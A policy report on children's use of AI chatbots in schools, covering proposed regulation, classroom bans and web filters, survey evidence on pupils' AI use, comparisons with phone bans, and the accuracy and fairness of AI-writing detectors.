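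A school chatbot that meets the definition would therefore have to follow the same rules. One hour is enough for a lesson, but only a parent can change the defaults, so a teacher couldn't give a pupil more time before an exam. A tutor that stores a pupil's mistakes from last month might also break the memory rule, although the law allows a chatbot to keep some educational settings.

Technology companies raised a similar worry about an earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. The industry group TechNet said it threatened "students' access to valuable AI-driven learning tools", Tech Policy Press reported. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for targeted safeguards and parental controls rather than blanket bans, and warns that the nearly 100 state bills so far could produce a confusing patchwork.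 McQue reports that companies are also trying to write the rules to exempt some of their main products. An exemption for education would be easy to justify but would need careful wording, because every maker of a general-purpose chatbot now offers a study mode.

### Should unsafe products stay out of class, or is supervised use safer?

Those who would keep chatbots out of class can point to OpenAI's own admission that its age checks make mistakes. Its teen version launched only in August 2026, so outsiders have had little time to test it. A school that assigns a chatbot, rather than just permitting it, also tells pupils to use it, may consent to data collection in their parents' place, and implies that the chatbot is trustworthy. If Raine started by using a chatbot for schoolwork, as the complaint alleges, some twelve-year-olds whose school introduces them to a general-purpose chatbot might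 also come to confide in it.

Supporters of supervised use point out that the lawsuits describe long, private conversations, which a pupil is unlikely to have during 20 minutes of maths practice with a teacher in the room. Schools can also negotiate protections that a child can't get alone. KSL NewsRadio reports that Utah's 2026 agreement with Google sets statewide privacy terms for using Gemini in a school system of about 680,000 pupils, and lets each district decide whether to use Gemini. Schools could teach the risks, too. Only 27% of American teenagers have discussed with their teachers what AI is and how it works, according to Zimmermann's *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens*.

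The argument for supervised use is convincing for lessons but much weaker for homework. A pupil who uses a school account at eleven at night has no teacher beside her, and staff who read the software's alerts the next morning may be too late to help. Safe use in class makes her safer at home only if it teaches her something that changes her habits. The privacy record is a reason for schools to buy any software carefully, whether or not it uses AI, so it supports testing products, as Utah did, more than banning chatbots.

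### Evidence that would decide between them

Deaths and serious self-harm are too rare for a trial to show whether chatbots make them more likely. If such an event happened to one pupil in 10,000 each year, researchers would expect five cases among the 50,000 pupils New York allows into its high school pilots. Even if chatbots raised the risk by half, there would be two or three more, which could easily be due to chance.

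Researchers would have to measure more common outcomes instead. A state could choose by lottery which schools introduce a supervised chatbot first, then survey pupils in all of them anonymously about how often they talk to any chatbot about personal problems and whether they would tell an adult if they were in trouble. If pupils in the chatbot schools confided in AI more than other pupils did, that would support keeping chatbots out of schools. If they confided in it less, or were more willing to tell an adult, supervised use would have a benefit beyond the lesson.

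Companies could help by publishing how many safety alerts they send per 10,000 hours of use, separately for school and personal accounts. A low rate on school accounts could mean that the accounts are safe, or that pupils who know staff can read their chats hold back or discuss their troubles on another app. The anonymous survey would therefore still be necessary.

Independent testers should also pose as pupils on the versions that schools buy, and repeat the tests whenever the company changes the model. Utah's method of recording what an app sends, and to whom, would work for chatbots too. It would be cheaper than a trial, and a district could require it before signing a contract.

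## What a school ban changes, and for which pupils

A school can enforce a chatbot ban only on its own devices, network and accounts. Pupils can also do homework on phones and home computers, so a ban may barely reduce how much they use AI. It may still change other things, such as what happens during lessons.

### How a block works, and what it misses

Most blocks rely on a web filter, a program that checks each site or app a pupil tries to open against a list sorted by category. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that the Los Angeles filter, Lightspeed, blocks all listed AI tools on district Chromebooks. The district has a similar program for tablets. Lightspeed is tied to the pupil's district account, so it also applies when she signs in to that account on a home computer. But the district cannot stop pupils from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices, and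 it has no rule against it.

A filter on a school's network works only while a device is connected to that network, but a filter on a laptop still works when the pupil takes the laptop home. If the pupil has no other computer, a laptop filter can therefore affect homework as much as lessons.

Filters don't help much against AI built into software that a school needs. A district can't block Google Classroom just to get rid of its Gemini tab, so an administrator has to turn the feature off in the settings. Google lets administrators sort accounts into groups and turn each service on or off by group.

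Schools cannot turn off some AI tools. Robbie Torney, who tests AI products for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, writes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that not even an administrator can turn off the AI in Google Search, which did all the homework in Common Sense Media's test. Los Angeles has told pupils not to interact with the AI summaries, according to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026). But a pupil who looks up a homework question may still see the answer at the top of the page.

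Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that generative AI is now "hard to disentangle" from other software. Predictive text sometimes uses it, as do design tools such as Canva. He thinks districts that announce a ban probably mean chatbots and other tools that write the essay or solve the maths problem. Kelly Clancy, of Parents for A.I. Caution, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try to restrict AI because it is everywhere. She is right that a partial block can be worth having, even if Canva still suggests poster layouts, but it achieves much less if pupils can use a search engine that does their homework.

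### Gemini opens to pupils of all ages

Google announced in June 2026 that it would open Gemini in Classroom to school pupils of all ages, and posted its notice to administrators on 4 August. The web version started reaching pupils on 10 August. Until then, the Gemini tab had been on only for students aged 18 and over. Pupils also got a "Learn with Gemini" option on assignments due soon.

Torney writes that several administrators told the New York Times they learned of the change only afterwards. Michael Martin, principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, heard about it from a news story, according to *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026). Ohio had just begun requiring every district to have an AI policy. Martin's school has Gemini turned off because teachers "as a whole haven't been trained to use it", though one teacher supervised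 a class trying the Gemini app in late August.

Google says that the June announcement gave schools time to prepare and that administrators can turn Gemini off at any time. The tab appeared only where pupils already had Gemini or the notebook tool, so Google didn't force a chatbot on schools that had refused one. But a school that missed the June post had only six days in August to consult parents and train teachers. Justin Reich complained to Jiang that the technology industry was now deciding when schools must deal with a new tool.

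Google could have avoided most of this by leaving the tab off until a school asked for it. A school that missed the notice would then have kept the arrangements it had chosen.

### Do pupils use AI less where schools ban it?

The USC survey is the most direct evidence. In November 2025 the researchers asked 348 teenagers, from a nationally representative panel of American households, about their school's rules and their own AI use. About a third said their school did not allow AI at all, and half said it had rules on when they could use it. Two-thirds of the teenagers used AI for schoolwork, and those at schools with bans used it just as much as those at schools without.

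The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Of the 348 teenagers, about 116 were in schools with a ban and about 232 were in schools without one. With groups of that size, chance could produce a gap of ten percentage points in either direction. If bans had cut the share of pupils using AI from 67% to 59%, the survey could easily have missed it.

Schools with and without bans may also have differed before the bans. If schools banned AI because their pupils were using it heavily, the bans could have reduced use only to the level of other schools. But bans were slightly more common in middle schools, where pupils generally use AI less, and that would make bans look more effective than they are. A survey taken on a single date can't separate these influences.

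Pupils under a ban may also have understated their use. USC tried to account for this by asking about their friends' use. More than 40% of the teenagers said most or all of their friends use AI for schoolwork "even when they are not supposed to".

It is also unclear what these teenagers meant by a ban. Some may have meant a blocked website, and others a rule in the school handbook. Estimates of how many schools ban AI vary widely, depending on who answers and what they are asked.

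| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| College Board, December 2024 | About 100 high school principals | The school network blocks all generative AI tools | 8% |
| College Board, December 2024 | Teachers of Advanced Placement (college-level) courses | The school doesn't allow AI tools at all | 12% |
| College Board, June 2025 | 364 high school and district administrators | The school or district doesn't allow pupils to use AI | 39% |
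| USC, November 2025 | 348 teenagers | The school doesn't allow AI at all | About a third |
| Common Sense Media, spring 2026 | 1,017 teenagers | The school bans AI | 23% |

According to the College Board's summary, nearly 40% of high schools "ban it outright". That is a strong reading of the administrators' answers, since few principals had blocked everything and few teachers reported a total ban. The groups answered six months apart and came from different schools, but many of the bans were probably rules with no technical block to enforce them. If so, the USC result is better evidence about such rules than about filters like the one in Los Angeles.

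Most schools were also becoming more permissive before the moratoriums of September 2026. Education Week reports that in a Gallup survey from early 2026, 65% of school pupils aged 14 to 18 said they could use AI for assignments, up from 55% a year earlier. The share who said they could use it on school computers rose from 36% to 49%.

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) found that 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had met a block on a school network or device. Of those, 59% had used a personal device instead, or about a quarter of all teenagers who use AI for schoolwork. The other 41% may have done the work themselves or used a different tool. The survey put these questions only to teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, so it left out anyone whom a block had deterred from doing so altogether.

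Some evidence from universities suggests that rules deter some students. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* found that school policy was the second most common reason American students gave for rarely or never using AI, after ethical concerns. But 57% of all the students used AI for coursework at least weekly, even though 53% said their college discouraged or prohibited it. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found that students at one selective college said they would use AI less under stricter rules, but that many students lack information about the rules. Students' stated intentions are also weaker evidence than what they do when a deadline is near.

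### What a ban might do even if total use stays the same

USC asked how often teenagers use AI for schoolwork, but not where they use it. A block could move all of that use from school to home without changing USC's total, and that might still be worthwhile. If a class works on the ticket problem with chatbots blocked, the pupils get at least one lesson of practice in writing the equations. The teacher also sees the pupils' own mistakes and doesn't have to watch thirty screens. Supporters of open use with checks need to be able to block chatbots too, because a quiz on a laptop can't show what pupils can do unaided if they can get the answers from a chatbot.

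A ban might also delay when children start using chatbots. This is more plausible for nine-year-olds than for teenagers, whose parents control less of their access outside school. USC surveyed only teenagers, so its finding isn't evidence against bans in primary schools.

A clear rule such as "not in school" is easy to remember and may help to set a norm. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 44% of teenagers said a teacher had ever discussed when they should and shouldn't use AI, and 28% said the rules varied a lot from teacher to teacher. But Common Sense Media warns that blocking tools becomes "a cat-and-mouse game" that leaves children with less support and adult oversight. Pupils may be reluctant to ask a teacher about something they aren't supposed to be doing.

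Parents who want to limit AI at home could point to the school's rule, if they know what it is. More than half of the adults in USC's survey were unsure of the rules at their children's schools. Only 9% of teenagers' parents thought their child used AI regularly for schoolwork, although 26% of the teenagers said they used it several times a week or daily. In an earlier survey by the same centre, 83% of families with children in secondary school and 96% of those with children in elementary school said the school had communicated no AI policy or that they didn't know of one, according to CRPE's *AI Is Moving Fast—But School Responses and Parent Opinions Are Not*. Parents are probably more likely to hear about a moratorium that makes the news than a policy on a website.

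### What phone bans suggest

Phone bans are the closest test of whether schools can keep out a technology that pupils own. The largest study, *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), examines pouches in which pupils lock their phones when they arrive at school. It compares changes in schools that adopted pouches with changes in similar schools that didn't, using data from more than 43,000 middle and high schools, according to *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate* (Zaske, 2026).

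The pouches greatly reduced phone use. Teachers estimated that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Phone signals recorded on school grounds had fallen by about 30% by the third year. Pupils' own use probably fell by more, because the signals also came from adults' phones and from phones that were on but not in use.

Average test scores hardly changed, however, and Allcott and colleagues can rule out a gain of more than about 0.008 standard deviations. Scores rose by about 0.024 standard deviations in high schools and fell by about half that much in middle schools. In the first year, suspensions rose by roughly 16% and pupils' well-being fell, but the discipline problems faded and well-being later rose above its starting level.

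Studies of single places have sometimes found larger effects. In a large Florida district, scores rose slightly in the second year of a ban, and better attendance explained about half the gain, according to Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025). David Figlio, who co-wrote the study, called the rise "meaningful but not game-changing". Allcott and colleagues found no improvement in attendance nationally. They also cite earlier studies that found higher scores after bans in England, particularly among weaker pupils, but no effect in Sweden.

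Schools also find it hard to keep enforcing a ban. Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff (2026) surveyed American teenagers in October 2025 and May 2026 for *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans*. The share who ever used a phone in core lessons rose from 28% to 42%, and 44% said their teachers had become less strict. Use rose by 10 points in schools that banned phones all day and by 18 points in schools with looser rules. Asked about their phone use outside school, 58% said the rules made no difference, 30% said they used their phones more, and 12% said less.

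These results suggest that a school can change what pupils do in the building if the rule is strict and teachers keep enforcing it. They are much weaker evidence about AI use in homework, which pupils mostly do after school, when their phone pouches are open. A teacher can also spot a phone on a desk more easily than an AI summary in a browser.

Phones and chatbots probably also affect learning differently. A phone mainly distracts pupils, and taking it away doesn't ensure that they pay attention. A chatbot can do the exercise for them, so taking it away in class may force them to practise. The small effect of phone bans on test scores therefore doesn't show that AI bans would have a small effect, and there is no good estimate of their effect.

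Phone bans may matter to AI policy because a filter on school laptops doesn't stop pupils from using chatbots on their phones. Locking the phones in pouches prevents this, at least until the end of the school day.

### Controls that only the companies have

Companies can limit chatbots where schools can't, and their defaults already differ widely. Microsoft's Copilot, unlike Gemini in Classroom, is off by default for school pupils. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes pupils, and its version of ChatGPT for teenagers runs on personal accounts. Anthropic's classroom product is only for teachers. Jiang reports that Gemini is the only chatbot available in schools to pupils of all ages.

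The screen lock that Mennuti describes can also restrict a class to a notebook of approved research material, but it works only during lessons and only on Chromebooks.

Chinese companies have gone further during the gaokao, the national college entrance exam. In June 2025 Bloomberg reported that several, including Tencent and Moonshot, had switched off photo recognition in their chatbots during exam hours. Nobody in the country, whether taking the exam or not, could photograph a question and get an answer from those apps on any device.

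This works for an exam because every candidate sits it on the same dates and the inconvenience to others lasts only a few days. Pupils do homework throughout the school year. A company could refuse to solve anything that looks like a school exercise, but it would then also refuse to help parents, teachers and adults who are studying. Limits on teenagers' accounts avoid that problem, but they depend on the company knowing the user's age.

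### Which pupils feel the difference

A block on school devices matters most to pupils who have no other device to work on. In the USC centre's spring 2025 survey, reported by CRPE, more than 40% of the highest-income parents said their teenager had used AI for school, compared with 19% of the lowest-income parents. The overall gap in teenagers' AI use between high- and low-income families had doubled in a year to 24 points. Part of this gap may exist only because better-off parents know more about what their children do online.

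Pupils' own reports are more mixed. Adair, Congiusta and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in High School Student, Parent, and Teacher Attitudes*, found that frequent use tends to rise with parents' education, but that 65% of Black and Hispanic students used AI often or sometimes for schoolwork, compared with 55% of White students. Access differed most between private and public schools. In private schools, 70% of the teachers surveyed said staff and pupils could access AI tools on the network, compared with 50% in public schools. Access hardly differed between richer and poorer public schools.

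If poorer pupils would have used a chatbot to understand their homework, blocking it widens the gap between them and classmates who have a laptop at home. But if they would mostly have copied answers, the block may protect them.

In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students some Python or game theory. They gave a randomly chosen two-thirds access to a chatbot, then had everyone take an exam without it. Students who copied the chatbot's answers gained little, while those who tried the problems first or checked its replies did better. Students from higher-ranked universities, and those who already knew more, were more likely to work in these better ways.

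The students chose how to use the chatbot, so ability may explain part of the difference. But if school pupils behave similarly, access to an open chatbot would help strong pupils most, and weaker pupils would lose less from a block than the income figures suggest. They might lose more if the block also removes supervised tutors, as the one in Los Angeles does.

Pupils with disabilities are a clearer case. Common Sense Media asked teenagers whether they had set up or adjusted an AI tool for their own learning needs, such as to take notes or read text aloud. Of those with a formal support plan for a disability, 44% had, compared with 34% of the rest. The smaller group had about 220 teenagers, so the true gap could be only a few points. Some of these tools do work that the lesson was never meant to require, such as decoding print in a history class.

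Pupils learning the language of instruction may lose useful help too, since some translation apps now run on generative AI. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios that technology has "a lot of benefits" for these pupils and for those with special needs, and that schools "shouldn't throw that out". New York's exemptions for both groups address much of this problem on paper, but a pupil's access still depends on a teacher knowing about the exemption and an administrator changing the settings. Lee expects many cases in which nobody is sure whether the rule covers a product.

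### How to find out more

No published study appears to follow pupils before and after a school bans AI. The direct evidence is a handful of surveys, mostly American, and none can show that a ban caused any difference in learning.

Researchers could now do better by using the phone study's method to compare changes in Los Angeles with changes in similar districts that have no moratorium. Records from practice software such as ALEKS would help, because they don't depend on pupils' honesty. If the moratorium reduced copying, pupils in Los Angeles should start spending longer on word problems again, relative to graph problems. But the Los Angeles school board also voted for sweeping limits on screen time in June 2026, so researchers would need another district that restricted AI alone to separate the effects of the two policies.

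## Can teachers tell whether a pupil used a chatbot?

A rule against using chatbots for homework depends on somebody noticing when a pupil breaks it, and many American teachers rely on software for this. In a national poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, more than 40% of teachers in grades 6 to 12 had used an AI detector in the 2024–25 school year, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). Broward County in Florida is paying more than $550,000 for three years of Turnitin, which sold schools plagiarism software long before it added an AI detector in 2023.

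Plagiarism software finds the source a pupil copied, so the teacher can compare the two texts. A chatbot usually writes something new, so there is no source to find. An AI detector gives only a prediction and a score, which a teacher can't check against anything, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out.

### How AI detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gives every possible next word a probability. After "Macbeth is a tragic", the word "hero" is very likely and "plumber" very unlikely. The detector runs the pupil's essay through a model and works out how surprising the words were on average, usually as a score called perplexity. The score is 4 if the model gave every word a one-in-four chance, and 50 if it gave every word a one-in-fifty chance. Chatbots tend to choose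 likely words, so detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Some also measure burstiness, which is how much the surprise varies across the text. But a pupil who writes plain, conventional sentences will also get a low perplexity score.

Other detectors are classifiers, programs trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to tell the two apart. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, reports that classifiers trained directly on whole essays tend to be slightly more accurate than those that use a list of measured features. But the results of whole-essay classifiers are harder to explain, and their accuracy can drop sharply when the essay question or the chatbot was not in their training data. Hao, who works for the testing organisation ETS, adds that asking a chatbot whether it wrote an essay is highly unreliable.

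With either method, somebody has to choose the score at which the software flags a text as AI-written. A higher cut-off means fewer false accusations but more missed cases. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an institution first decide what share of honest writers it is willing to accuse, then set the cut-off to match.

### How often detectors accuse honest writers

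In the newest independent test, the research group Epoch AI tried the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026. It gave them 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 established authors had published before ChatGPT existed. Pangram, a trained classifier, and GPTZero, which relies on perplexity and burstiness, flagged none of these as AI-written. Originality.ai, another classifier, flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction. When the researchers had chatbots write 297 passages from simple prompts of a few words, each detector missed at most two.

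A clean result on 495 passages doesn't mean the error rate is zero. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest texts would still make no mistakes on a test that size about one time in twenty. The human writers in Epoch AI's test were also professionals, whose prose may be easier to recognise as human than a fourteen-year-old's homework.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the detectors GPTZero and Pangram on essays from real applications to an American master's programme. The applications dated from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. The detectors labelled between 0% and 0.3% of the essays AI-written. When the researchers also counted essays labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing, the highest rate rose to 2.8%. Each applicant wrote five essays, so by this broader count Pangram flagged at least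 one essay from almost 12% of the applicants in one year.

Detectors make more errors on short texts. In Jabarian and Imas's test, the three commercial detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written at most 1% of news articles, blogs, novel extracts and résumés, but up to 2.4% of customer reviews, which averaged about 80 words. The researchers tuned each detector's cut-off on the same texts, so a school should expect somewhat worse results.

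*Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) tested 13 detectors on more than 280,000 samples of university students' work. The detectors did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and computer code. They were also biased against science and engineering writing, which tends to follow set formulas. These results are discouraging for schools because most homework is short and lab reports are formulaic.

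Detectors also struggle with essays written partly by a pupil and partly by a chatbot. In a test of 81 essays that Times Higher Education reported in June 2026, Turnitin flagged no essay that a person had written alone. But it often overstated the AI share in essays with a little AI text and understated it in essays with a lot. A pupil who let a chatbot rewrite her opening paragraph could look as if she had used it for much more.

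| Test | Honest writing | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Passages of about 500 words by established authors | 0% (Pangram, GPTZero); 4% (Originality.ai) |
| Isley and colleagues | Application essays, 2020–22 | 0–0.3%; up to 2.8% if "mixed" counts |
| Jabarian and Imas | News, blogs, novels and résumés | 0–1% (commercial detectors) |
| Jabarian and Imas | Short customer reviews | 0.5–2.4% (commercial detectors) |

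### Writers working in a second language

The best-known criticism of AI detectors is that they are biased against people who learned English as a second language. Weixin Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the 2023 study behind this criticism, which Liang led. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum for people taking TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors almost always recognized the eighth-graders' essays as human-written, but on average they flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model found their wording easy to predict. People writing in a second language often use a narrower range of words, which makes their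 text more predictable.

Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. A teacher who tries several tools until one confirms a suspicion could therefore accuse nearly every such writer.

Turnitin responded that its own detector showed a significant gap only on texts shorter than the 300 words it asks for. Later tests suggest that the bias depends heavily on the product. Isley and colleagues found no difference in false flags between international and American applicants. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors, and the four that used the simplest predictability measures flagged almost everything. When the researchers tested versions that a professional editor had corrected without changing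 the content, one detector's false-flag rate fell from 17% to 8%, while another's rose from 25% to 32%.

The 2023 explanation doesn't hold in every language either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictable essays than native speakers, the reverse of the English result.

The 61% figure therefore describes tools from early 2023 and shouldn't be quoted as the error rate of current commercial detectors. But free online detectors may be no better than the ones Park and colleagues tested, and few teachers will know which kind they are using.

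### What a flag proves

If a teacher sets 150 pupils 20 assignments each in a year, they hand in 3,000 pieces of work. Suppose chatbots wrote 600 of these and pupils wrote the other 2,400. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the pupils' own work would flag 24 of those pieces, and one that wrongly flags 4% would flag 96. If the detector also catches 99% of the chatbot work, it correctly flags 594 pieces. About one flag in 26 would then be wrong at the 1% error rate, and about one in seven at the 4% rate.

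Those odds depend on how many pupils cheat, which the teacher doesn't know. If chatbots wrote only 60 of the 3,000 pieces, the same detector would wrongly flag about 29 pieces at a 1% false-positive rate and about 118 at 4%. About a third of all flags would be wrong at the lower rate and two-thirds at the higher one. A flag is therefore weakest as evidence when few pupils cheat.

The risk to each pupil also grows with each assignment. If errors fell at random, a pupil who did all 20 assignments herself would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag at the 1% rate, and a 56% chance at 4%. In practice errors probably cluster on pupils with certain writing styles, so fewer pupils would be falsely flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly.

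A teacher can't tell from a detector's score which of the flagged pieces are honest work. She can prove that a source in the essay doesn't exist, that the essay answers a different question, or that the pupil can't explain a word in it. Turnitin tells schools not to use its score as the only basis for punishing a student, and several universities have stopped using detectors. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* reports Vanderbilt's calculation that a 1% error rate on the 75,000 papers it had run through Turnitin in a year would mean about 750 false accusations. A committee concluded in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026) that detectors had too little value to justify adopting them or using their output as evidence of misconduct.

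### Teachers' own judgement

Teachers who rely on instinct do much worse than the better software. Waltzer, Cox and colleagues asked 69 high school teachers and 140 pupils to identify the ChatGPT essay in pairs where a pupil had written the other. Guessing would give 50%. Teachers got 70% right and pupils 62%, and people who felt sure were no more accurate, according to UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*. Teachers marking homework don't have the advantage of knowing that exactly one of two essays is fake. In *Do teachers spot AI?*, 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers couldn't pick out ChatGPT's texts from among pupils' essays, and both groups were overconfident.

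University staff do little better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one in which 63 German lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. A teacher with those error rates would wrongly suspect 864 of the 2,400 honest pieces in the example. In Isley and colleagues' study, admissions staff who compared an AI essay with a human one would have found the AI essay more suspicious about 70% of the time. However, the study used a detector to classify the essays, so some may have been misclassified.

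People who use chatbots a lot can be far better at recognising chatbot writing. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which five frequent users, deciding by majority vote, misjudged only one of 300 articles. That suggests teachers could learn the skill, but no school can have five experts read every essay.

All these tests used writing by strangers. A teacher who has read a pupil's classwork since September knows her spelling, vocabulary and usual mistakes. That should help, but it can mislead, because a pupil may improve quickly or get help from a parent.

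A detector's report can also bias a teacher's judgement of the work. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper with an invented detection report that put the AI share at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw the higher number gave the paper lower marks and lower ratings for originality, language and logic. Marking a few stock phrases in red in the report also made teachers more inclined to intervene. A teacher can avoid this bias by marking the essay before opening the report.

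### Drafts and version histories

Many word processors keep a record of a document's edits. John Grady, who teaches at Shaker Heights High School in Ohio, puts every essay through GPTZero and looks further if the score is above 50%. He checks how long the pupil spent on the document and how many edits they made, and if he finds little time and few edits, he asks the pupil about it. He told NPR that pupils who have used AI admit it about 75% of the time. They then have to rewrite the essay for less credit.

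Hao explains that such records help because people who are composing pause, type in bursts, and go back to change what they wrote, and most of that pattern is missing when someone pastes in or retypes a finished text. The evidence comes mainly from supervised computer-based tests, where the examiner controls the software. Homework is harder to judge, because a pupil who drafts by hand and types up the result will leave a history that looks like copying.

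A version history is better evidence that a pupil did the work than that she didn't. Two weeks of false starts and rewritten paragraphs strongly suggest that she wrote the essay herself. A teacher can make the check fairer by telling pupils in advance where to write and by collecting their notes and a first draft. These records still don't show whether the ideas came from a chatbot on her phone.

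### Agents that do the coursework

AI agents extend the problem from essays to whole online courses. An agent can open a lesson, read the material, post in the class discussion and take tests for a pupil. The learning platform may record all of this as activity on the pupil's own account.

Companies responded cautiously when AI agents reached ordinary users in 2025. Instructure, which makes the learning platform Canvas, told instructors who wanted agents blocked that it would rather develop sound ways to teach with them. Google tested a "homework help" button in Chrome that appeared on course pages, and paused the test after teachers complained.

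### How much cheating is there?

Teachers can't reliably spot cheating, so estimates of its scale come mostly from asking pupils, and the answers depend on how researchers ask. Rismanchian and colleagues cite large surveys that asked high school pupils directly and found little or no change in dishonest behaviour since before ChatGPT. They also cite studies that used indirect methods and found that 20% to 34% of college students had used AI to cheat.

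A list experiment estimates how many students hand in AI work without asking any of them to admit it. Researchers give half the students three harmless statements, such as "I have missed a deadline", and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same list plus "I have handed in work that an AI wrote". If the first group averages 1.60 and the second 1.85, about 25% of students have handed in AI work. People are more honest when nobody can identify them. But these figures come from college students, and they don't distinguish someone who cheated once from someone who does it every week.

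Not all direct surveys show stability. One that Do cites found that the share of British undergraduates who put AI-written text straight into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. Evidence of what students actually do suggests even higher rates. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants to a master's programme in 2025 submitted at least one essay that AI had mostly written, although all had signed a statement that they hadn't used it. Pupils are also spending less time on online word problems, which suggests copying but doesn't show how many pupils do it.

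The stable figures for high schools could still be accurate for cheating overall. Copying from classmates was common before chatbots, and some pupils may have switched to a more convenient source. In that case the share of pupils who cheat would stay the same, but those pupils could cheat more often and in more subjects.

Pupils also disagree with teachers, and with each other, about what counts as cheating. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* reports that only 45% of students in RAND's December 2025 survey thought getting direct answers to homework from AI was cheating. Nearly 80% said that using AI to understand an assignment wasn't cheating, and 72% said the same about brainstorming. A pupil who copies answers but doesn't regard it as cheating will truthfully tell a survey that she never cheats. Only about a third of the students said their school had a schoolwide policy,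 so many of them have had to decide for themselves what is allowed.

### When an accusation goes to court

An American court case shows what evidence can persuade a judge that a pupil used a chatbot. In 2023 a pupil at Hingham High School in Massachusetts handed in material for a history project that cited non-existent books. Turnitin flagged the text, and the document's revision history showed that he had spent about 52 minutes in it, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours in theirs. The school gave him low marks for that part of the project and a Saturday detention. His parents sued, arguing that the handbook had no rule about AI.

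In November 2024 a federal judge refused to order the school to change the grade while the case continued. He found that the pupil had been told the rules on academic honesty, and that anyone in the pupil's position would have understood that copying text from an AI broke them. The invented books and the 52 minutes were stronger evidence for the school than the detector's score could have been alone.

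In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for university students in England and Wales, published four cases about AI accusations. It had upheld three of the complaints at least in part. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, describes the universities' mistakes. One student told a panel about using Google to find synonyms, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. That university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Another university didn't show the student the evidence before the interview.

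In another case, the university itself cleared an autistic student after reconsidering. The same software had wrongly flagged the student's work once before, which fits the suspicion that it makes more mistakes with some writers than others.

These disputes suggest that schools should state the rule before setting the work, show the pupil all the evidence, and listen to the pupil's explanation before deciding. A school that does this will find some cases it can't prove, and will have to drop them.

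### Time and trust

If the teacher in the example spends 15 minutes talking to the pupil about each of the 618 pieces that the better detector flags, the conversations take more than 150 hours, or about four working weeks. Nearly all of that time goes on pupils who did use a chatbot. Broward's director of innovative learning defends Turnitin because it saves teachers time by scanning work quickly. It does save time on reading for signs of AI, but somebody still has to talk to the pupils whose work it flags.

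Honest pupils also lose time because of detectors. Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, lost marks on a piece about the music she likes after a detector gave a 31% probability that she had used AI. The co-founder of GPTZero says that a score under 50% from his product means the text is more likely human. Ostovitz asked her teacher to try another detector, but the teacher never saw the message. After meeting Ostovitz's mother in November, the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI. Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

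Other pupils worry that they will be accused of using a chatbot. In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, 32% of students' posts mentioned detectors, compared with 20% of teachers' posts. One student wrote, "I'm scared this will happen to me in the future." Another said that ChatGPT had written their last three essays and no teacher had noticed.

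A researcher who surveyed 435 American school staff, most of them in Wisconsin, between spring 2025 and spring 2026 found that cheating and plagiarism were common concerns, Fortune reported. Zi Shi, a pupil at Shaker Heights whose first language is Mandarin, had an assignment flagged that he says he wrote himself, using Grammarly only to tidy it. He thinks a detector should work like a smoke alarm, which sometimes goes off when nothing is burning. That is a sensible way to use one, provided the teacher investigates before punishing anybody.

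## Can homework be checked by testing the pupil without AI?

A teacher who can't prove who wrote a piece of homework can still find out what the pupil learned from it. She can ask the pupil to do a similar task without a chatbot, or to explain the homework. A policy of allowing chatbots and checking homework depends on these methods, but schools with a ban or a supervised tutor can use them too.

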